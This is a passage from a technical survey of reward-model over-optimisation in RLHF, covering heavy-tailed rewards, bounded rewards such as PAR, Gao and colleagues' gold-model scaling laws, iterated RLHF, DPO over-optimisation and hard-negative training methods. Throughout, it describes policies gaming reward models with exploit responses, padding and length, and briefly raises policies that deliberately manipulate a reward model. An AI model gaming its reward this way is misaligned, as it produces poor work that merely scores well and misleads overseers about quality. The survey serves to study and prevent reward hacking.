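"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, hence light-tailed, although one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The paper also reports a direct search for high-scoring text. A policy that used the best text found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, which is more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so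 it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality, with the largest errors tending to occur on poor responses. The exploit response in the first example is poor and has a large error.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments that vary how heavy the tail is. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The relationship between proxy and gold reward was steadier with penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalise large increases in the probability of rare responses more than KL does. Under the order-2 penalty, the three heavy-tailed policies in the table have penalties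 of 2.4, 4.6 and 9.2 nats, so the most extreme policy no longer has the smallest penalty.

Near misses with ordinary scores give the reward model little information about its extreme scores. Exploit responses come from the upper tail of the scores, and training on them can lower that tail. But a heavy tail always contains still higher scores, so the correction has to generalise to responses that nobody found. Exploit responses are better suited to correcting light-tailed errors that depend on quality, because each one gives the reward model a training example that is both overrated and poor.

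### Bounding the reward

Developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by putting a limit on the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which transforms the reward model's score before the policy trains on it:

training reward = average over reference responses of σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the policy's response, and r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt from the starting policy. By the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal, as they are on average when training begins. It can't exceed 1, so it is hardly higher for a response ten points above the reference than for one five points above.

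Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set, so it can score below the final checkpoint in the table.

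| Training reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse but didn't raise the peak. It also kept its win rate through a second pass, while the rescaled reward did not. According to the abstract, PAR beats its competitors by at least 5 points, but in these results it leads the rescaled reward by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.

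The choice of bound matters. The win rate still fell with the log-sigmoid reward, which has a fixed ceiling. The clipped reward's ceiling rises with the average score, so it doesn't limit how high scores can go over a whole run.

Some of the collapse may come from unstable training rather than from mistakes in the reward model. A model trained with PPO on the unchanged score ended up answering a request for presentation slides with phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics". When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with unbounded scores. They argue that PAR stabilises the critic by limiting the variance of rewards, but the limit they prove requires discounting future rewards, which their experiments did not do.

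Bounding the reward leaves the ranking unchanged. In the four-response example, with the fair response as the reference, PAR gives the good response 0.73 and the exploit response 0.95, so best-of-N makes the same choices as before. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.5, bounding cuts the exploit response's share from 37% to 0.7%, but with β at 0.05 the share with bounding is 55%. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking if training lasts long enough, and they present PAR as giving developers more time to stop.

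A ceiling on the reward also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards are clipped. For a language model, PAR would penalise a disastrous response scarcely more than a bad one. It also shrinks the differences between near misses that are far better than the reference, so what a reward model learns from comparing them has little effect on the policy. Exploit responses remain useful because they can change the ranking, which bounding the reward can't do.

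### Decent responses that look bad

The arguments so far concern poor responses that look good. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking when it results from chance errors in sparse data, as in their example with one unlucky label. In Type II reward hacking, a decent response looks bad because it appears in few comparisons and happens to lose them, so training makes the policy stop doing something it did well.

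Preference training can provably make a policy worse even when the starting policy is already the best available. With a probability of at least about 10%, one unlucky comparison leads DPO and several similar methods to a policy more than 0.1 worse than the starting one. Some of these methods penalise divergence from the starting policy, but that doesn't prevent the loss.

Their method, POWER, addresses Type I by training the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, a form of the pessimism described in the previous section. It replaces the KL penalty with a measure of the policy's randomness, weighted to discourage long responses. This reduces to a Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that makes the preferred responses in the data more likely. In the Type I example, the best response is preferred many times and the worst only once, so the added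 term outweighs the unlucky label. With 1,000 comparisons, a weight of 0.005 on that term is enough.

POWER alone fails in the Type II example, losing more than 0.2, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Each label starts as recorded and gradually moves towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. The policy learns frequently compared pairs before their labels have moved far, and changes little on rarely compared ones.

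The combined method, POWER-DL, beat DPO by 4.5 to 13 points in length-adjusted win rate across four AlpacaEval 2.0 tests with 8-billion-parameter models. Dynamic labels accounted for about 2 to 3.6 points of its score. The results cover only finished models, with no curves of proxy and gold reward during training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking.

A search for exploit responses looks for high scores, so it can't find Type II errors, which are good responses with low scores. It can even create such errors if some of the responses that *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* adds to the training data as rejected are unusual but good, because the reward model then learns to give them low scores.

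Near misses can correct a Type II error if they compare the underrated response with others of similar quality and several people label each pair. With a single label, a near miss is almost as likely to cause such an error as to fix one. If the underrated response appears in no other comparison, that label is the only training data the reward model has about it.

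## Experiments on how over-optimisation grows with optimisation and data

Theory shows that an imperfect reward model can mislead a policy, but not how soon this happens with real language models or how much extra training data would delay it. Most experiments measure this using a method that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a fixed gold reward model replaces human labellers.

### The gold-model method

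Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 family, with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy in most experiments. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies of different sizes on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO, recording the gold score along the way.

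Scores from different reward models have no common zero point, so the experiments shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 on the curves is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They measured optimisation by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas describe the gold reward well:

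best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the curve and differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly that gain erodes.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-N formula passed a stricter test, because they chose it after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

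### Where the curves peak

The best-of-N curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). The caption of the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), but that is the peak's position. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

These are the figures for an invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

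| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain. After the peak, the gain declines slowly as N grows, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. With a worse proxy (β = 0.5), the peak is half as high and comes at 1 nat, or about six samples. In that case, 150 samples are enough to wipe out the gain.

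For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward peaks at βd. The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. With β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation before the gold reward declines.

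Hard negatives could delay over-optimisation by lowering β in these formulas, but they would prevent it only if they reduced β to zero or below over the whole range tested.

Both formulas allow only one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that, as N grows in best-of-N, the gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The result is stated for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too general. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for the 90% of responses with the lowest proxy scores, 2 for the next 9%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 6 for the top 0.01%. The average gold reward is then 1.08 at N = 1, 1.47 at N = 10, 0.28 at N = 300 and 3.79 at N = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. There can be at most one peak if the gold reward first rises and then falls as the proxy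 score increases. This would be the case for a reward model that is right about ordinary responses and wrong about its highest-scoring ones. Experiments keep finding a single peak, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports one for standard best-of-N sampling.

### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed and found that the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so nearly all of the benefit came from a smaller β.

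More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. For a proxy with 12 million parameters, extra comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

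Any experiment with hard negatives needs to control for the amount of data. Adding 10,000 hard negatives to a reward model's usual data also gives it 10,000 more comparisons, and the extra data alone should make it more robust. The fair control is a reward model trained with 10,000 extra ordinary comparisons.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more training data. They call their evidence weak, and all their test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

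Policy size affected over-optimisation less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Under reinforcement learning, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. It only made the policy stop drifting sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but only a better reward model would raise that peak.

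### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings an average gain in gold reward of

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality.

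The gold reward declines only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. They attribute β mostly to failures of this kind, and they attribute the difference between the early slopes of the gold reward (α) and the proxy reward to noise.

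They didn't test this interpretation separately. If it is right, near misses drawn from ordinary responses should mostly raise α, because they reduce noise where the reward model already has data. Exploit responses should mostly lower β.

### Fresh comparisons from the optimised policy

Developers can also go back for new labels. After a round of training they compare responses from the new policy, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k:

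k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to fail once the rounds became short enough.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on a small scale. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the main proxies 70 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The proxy and gold curves moved closer together with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setup they tried.

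The best results came from resetting the policy to its starting point before each round, so the distances never added up as they do in the formula. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that had already over-optimised rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best, possibly because that dataset was larger. Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on 1,000 comparisons, either the newest ones or a mixture from every round, which gave these proxies no more data than the first. When policies were optimised against the first proxy, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but it stayed positive against the later ones. The choice of responses to compare therefore mattered as well as their number. The later comparisons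 came from policies that had been optimised against a proxy, so some of them probably included exploit responses, though nobody selected them for that.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Under DPO and related methods, there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The policy defines an implicit reward instead:

implicit reward = b × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

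Here b is the weight on the KL penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods over-optimise anyway. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They used DPO and two variants that apply a different loss to the gap in implicit reward, and ran each method with seven values of b. IPO pulls the gap towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

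The hump appeared with all three methods. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found for policy size, perhaps because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

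Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula and has the same form as Gao's best-of-N formula. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't favour either of Gao's two formulas.

DPO is known to produce longer and longer responses, so Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length was behind the over-optimisation by adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model had better length-adjusted win rates, but it still over-optimised, possibly more than the uncorrected model, and it did worse than that model at low KL divergence. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with tighter KL budgets, which suggests that a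 model with little capacity relies on simple features first.

Among models of the same size, those whose implicit reward ranked more comparisons correctly didn't produce better summaries.

Part of the reason may be that comparisons don't directly constrain the probability of responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. In the data, A and B are compared twice, and each wins once. If the starting policy makes A and B equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises DPO's loss. That includes a policy that gives A and B half the time each, and one that gives them 1% of the time each and C the other 98%, although C was never judged. More comparisons of A and B would not limit how often the policy gives C, whether or not the losing response was a near miss.

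### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, starting from a simplified model in which they could prove a limit.

The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons. The base policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns μ on average. A trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, provided that its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. (In this model K is a budget in nats, and σ is a spread, not the logistic function.) Aouad and colleagues prove that

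average gain over the base policy ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain. The first comes from the KL budget and uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Taking f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number, gives

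gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the comparisons. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ. The policy can do no better than choose the best suitable response in the comparisons, or another response with expected reward μ. The expected maximum of that many normal rewards exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

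With p = 1, the second limit grows very slowly:

| Comparisons M | Limit on the gain | KL budget at which the two limits meet |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 7.1 nats |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 11.0 nats |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 nats |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 10%. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 nats more optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. Their method is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt, as far as the KL budget allows. When both the budget and the dataset are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The same holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels if each response is ranked by its share of wins.

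The theorem limits how high the gold reward can go, but it doesn't predict that the reward will fall. To prove that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given all the labels. The average proxy reward then equals the average gold reward for every policy, so over-optimisation can't happen. The gold reward can decline only if the proxy differs from that expected value, as a trained network's output does.

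### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they split these at random into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and ran best-of-N for N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

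They then fitted these peaks with a + b × g(M), trying four functions g. The table gives the share of variation each explains (R²). "Tilting" replaces best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem.

| Proxy, labels, method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
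| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, because over this range of M the first is very nearly a linear function of the second. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit isn't statistically significant. With exact labels, √log M fits the larger proxies better. Because a and b are free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the constants in the theorem.

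The experiment also differs from the model in that every test response answers a new prompt, whereas labels in the model are informative only about the responses that people compared. Any gain in the experiment must therefore come from the network's ability to generalise, which the model represents only through p. If p were 1, the 8-nat ceiling on best-of-N would be the tighter limit for any dataset of more than about 1,500 comparisons. For the amount of data to remain the tighter limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.5%.

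The gold rewards were not normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The researchers enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

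### When rewards decide which pairs to compare

The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their gold rewards. Mining hard negatives breaks this assumption, because the choice of a pair then carries information about its gold rewards before anyone labels it. A developer who looks for near misses to the best response adds unusually good responses to the data, and one who looks for exploit responses adds unusually bad ones.

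The gain can then far exceed the limit. In an extreme case, someone who knows the gold rewards of a million responses pairs the best one with a random one. The single label identifies the better response, and a policy that always gives that response gains about 4.9σ, while the theorem's limit for one comparison, with p = 1, is 1.5σ.

Nobody mining hard negatives has such knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show how much of this advantage they could get. Aouad and colleagues leave the question of choosing comparisons based on earlier results to future work. So the 10% gain from ten times the data isn't evidence that hard negatives must give equally poor returns.

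*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) used a fixed reward model to choose pairs, matching the best of N responses with either a random response or the worst one. With N = 16, a proxy needed 2,048 comparisons to reach the accuracy that took 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. These pairs are easier than random ones, so the result agrees with the earlier calculation that a wide gap usually gives more information about a feature than a narrow one. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether such a proxy would be more resistant to over-optimisation.

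### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Later work such as *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also includes a synthetic test, but the gold model's mistakes limit what such tests can show. In one sample from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked "A sponge", the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 picked a description of a pothole, which counted as an improvement by the study's measure because the gold model scored it at 0.55.

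These experiments cannot detect mistakes that the gold model and the proxy share. If both score confident prose too highly, a policy can write more and more confidently without lowering the gold reward, and the experiment will understate over-optimisation. The risk is greatest when the two models are closely related, as in Gao's experiments, where both came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families.

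Synthetic labels also match the gold reward by construction, whereas human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a response only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. Rafailov and colleagues avoided synthetic labels by training on human comparisons, but they still used a language model, GPT-4, as the judge, so some of the decline they measured could reflect differences between its judgements and those of the people who labelled the data.

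The consistency of synthetic labels is a particular problem for hard negatives, because it could make near misses look far more useful than they would be with human labellers. It takes hundreds of human labels to settle a near miss with a gap of 0.2, but Gao's gold model always labels it correctly, so one label is enough. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random instead, but went back to exact ones because the results were noisier. Aouad and colleagues ran a noisy version, in which about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones, and the gold reward still grew roughly as √log M. However, their noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it included none of the circular or context-dependent preferences that people have.

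## Experiments that add near misses to the training rankings

Researchers have added near misses to preference data in several ways or given them more weight in the loss. Most of these experiments measured the reward model's accuracy or the finished policy's quality. Few tracked quality as optimisation continued, which is the only way to tell whether near misses prevent over-optimisation, delay it or do neither.

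### Hard Preference Sampling

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS; Zou, Lin et al., 2025) trains a policy directly on rankings. Like DPO, it uses the policy's implicit reward r instead of a separate reward model.

The Plackett–Luce loss covers every choice in a ranking, including which of two bad responses is less bad. Zou and colleagues argue that this teaches the policy to prefer mildly harmful answers to very harmful ones, when it should avoid both. They keep only the choice of the best response out of n:

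loss = −log [exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_n))]

This loss already pushes hardest against rejected responses with a high implicit reward. HPS adds another weight, based on a reward estimate from a different model:

q(y) = exp(γ × estimated reward of y) / (sum of the same quantity over all rejected responses)

The number γ controls how strongly the weights favour hard negatives. These are the weights for the rejected answers about boiling water, if the estimates equal the gold rewards:

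| Rejected answer | Estimated reward | γ = −5 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.6 | 0% | 33% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Padded | 0.3 | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Recipe | −2.0 | 100% | 33% | 2% | 0% |

To save computation, HPS draws a single rejected response for each prompt, with probability q. Training took 64 hours of GPU time, compared with 168 for whole rankings and 63 for ordinary pairs. With N rejected responses to draw from, the loss for the sampled response y is then

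loss = −log σ(r₁ − r(y) − log N)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with an offset. For N = 99 the offset is 4.6, so the loss stays large until the preferred response's reward exceeds the sampled response's by more than that. Taken literally, the formula encourages wide margins even when the sampled response is easy to reject.

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. They generated 100 more replies to each prompt and scored them with a separate reward model. They raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the first half used mostly easy negatives and hard ones came only later. The pairwise baseline was DPO on the best and worst replies in each list, which are the easiest pair to tell apart.

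The average reward margin was 0.349 with the baseline and 2.723 with HPS. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the two policies' replies almost equally, at 0.431 and 0.430. It gave the starting policy's replies 0.425, so DPO barely raised the score with either method.

HPS scored higher than the baseline on other measures. With the language model Qwen2.5-72B as judge, HPS won 59% of comparisons with the baseline, lost 14% and tied the rest. Twenty people also rated replies to 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. HPS averaged 3.93, the pairwise baseline 3.82 and the starting policy 3.63. With so few prompts, the 0.11 gap between HPS and the baseline could depend on which ones the researchers picked.

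The measures disagreed more on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The independent reward model's score was lower with HPS (0.407) than with the baseline (0.417), and about the same as for the starting policy. The judge still preferred HPS by 56% to 11%.

### Why a wider margin is not resistance

Zou and colleagues treat a wider margin as a sign that the policy will produce fewer harmful replies. But the margin is the preferred reply's log probability ratio minus the rejected reply's, so it compares only those two replies. A policy can widen it by moving probability from the rejected reply to replies outside the pair, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example of a response that nobody had judged. Those replies may be worse than the rejected one.

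The margin can also grow because the policy has moved further from its starting point. On the preferred test replies, the KL figure was 11.8 for HPS and 8.5 for the baseline. When Zou and colleagues raised the weight on the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.25, the margins were close, at −0.146 for HPS and −0.206 for the baseline. With a weight of 1, the baseline's margin was slightly higher.

Longer lists produced wider HPS margins, from 0.600 with 5 replies to 2.723 with 100. This could be because longer lists contain harder negatives, or because log N rises from 1.4 to 4.6. The ablations vary the number of replies and the KL weight but not γ, so they can't separate the two explanations.

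Zou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on HPS's estimation error that grows linearly with n, while their bound for whole rankings grows with n². Comparing upper bounds doesn't show which error is smaller, and their proof for whole rankings builds on the loose one by Zhu and colleagues.

Another theorem states that, as γ grows, HPS maximises the gap between the preferred response and the highest-scoring rejected one. The proof treats the estimated reward and the policy's implicit reward as interchangeable. In practice, a response that only the policy overrates gets a low estimated reward, so HPS seldom samples it.

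The estimates can also be wrong. If the invented proxy scores from the boiling-water example replace the gold rewards, γ = 5 gives the padded answer 97% of the weight and the near miss 3%. If people had picked the good answer as the best, HPS would then train the policy mainly to avoid the padded answer, which exploits the reward model. But if the same reward model also picked the best response, the policy would learn to produce the padded answer.

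### Giving large gaps more weight

LiPO-λ, a method from *LiPO* (2024), reduces the influence of near misses. It also trains a policy on ranked lists through DPO's implicit reward, but multiplies the loss for each pair by

|G_i − G_j| × |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|

G increases with a response's quality, and the rank is the response's position in the policy's current ordering. Zou and colleagues define G as 2 to the power of the reward. With this G, when the policy orders the boiling-water answers correctly, the pair of the good answer and the near miss gets 8% of the total weight, and the pair of the good answer and the recipe gets 45%.

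The Bradley–Terry gradient is still larger for close pairs, so the two effects partly cancel. If the policy's rewards equal the gold rewards, the near-miss pair supplies 31% of the training signal, compared with about 45% under the ordinary pairwise loss. The pair with the good and padded answers supplies 46%.

The weights come from research on ranking search results, where they help optimise a measure that gives most credit for putting the best items first. That measure tests only the ordering of a given list, so it doesn't cover the new responses a policy finds when it trains against a reward.

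Adaptive margins also strengthen the signal from large gaps. They add a target m to the reward model's loss, and m is larger when the preference is stronger:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

For an easy pair that the reward model separates by 4 points, a target of m = 3 raises its gradient weight from 0.018 to 0.27. A near miss with a target close to zero keeps its weight of about 0.45.

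*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested such a margin on the 10% of a dataset's pairs with the strongest preferences, which are the opposite of near misses. The margin alone brought only minor improvements, which the researchers attributed to the large differences already present in these pairs. It worked better when combined with soft labels, which replace all-or-nothing preferences with probabilities.

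The target m can be set in several ways. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) derives m from the reward model's confidence and reports better reward accuracy and downstream results. It warns that the wrong margin can penalise small differences in quality too heavily. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The margin of the weaker preference becomes a target for the stronger one. Without a limit on these margins, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode during training.

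*ResponseRank* (2025) estimates the strength of a preference from how long the labeller took, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is clear. It ranks the times only within groups, such as the labels from one person, and ignores their exact values, so that a slow reader's clear preferences don't look like near misses. The method could make single labels on near misses more useful, because a slow choice suggests a small difference even when the label is wrong.

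None of these methods helps with an exploit response that is missing from the data, because it has no margin to correct.

### Off-topic negatives

A reward model may improve on difficult comparisons without added near misses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. Such a response may be long, polished and well formatted, so the reward model can reject it reliably only by checking it against the prompt. The paper also added pairs of off-topic responses, which count as ties. These pairs needed no manual labelling, and their labels are almost always right.

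The procedure starts from 700,000 preference pairs and creates 14 new pairs for each one, most of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability differed from the correct one by at least 0.2. When a pair compared an on-topic response with an off-topic one, they kept it only if the model gave the right answer a probability of 80% or less.

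The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs, so roughly a third of the new pairs tested passed the filter. These negatives are easy for people to recognise but weren't easy for the first reward model. Where that model scored the off-topic response higher, the negative was an exploit response rather than a near miss.

The reward model here takes both responses as input at once and predicts which one people would prefer. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, the added data raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat comparisons, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

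Liu and colleagues also used the two reward models to select or train policies. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Policy | Ordinary reward model | With off-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Going from 8 to 64 samples raised the win rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 points with the new one. The new model's advantage grew with optimisation, which is some evidence that it resists over-optimisation. But best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, and neither win rate had begun to fall.

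Much of the gain came from shorter responses. With 64 samples, responses averaged 2,992 characters under the ordinary model and 1,770 under the new one. ODIN, a method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% with DPO, so correcting for length alone gave more than three quarters of the improvement. The new reward model also trained on over three times as many pairs, with no control for the amount of data.

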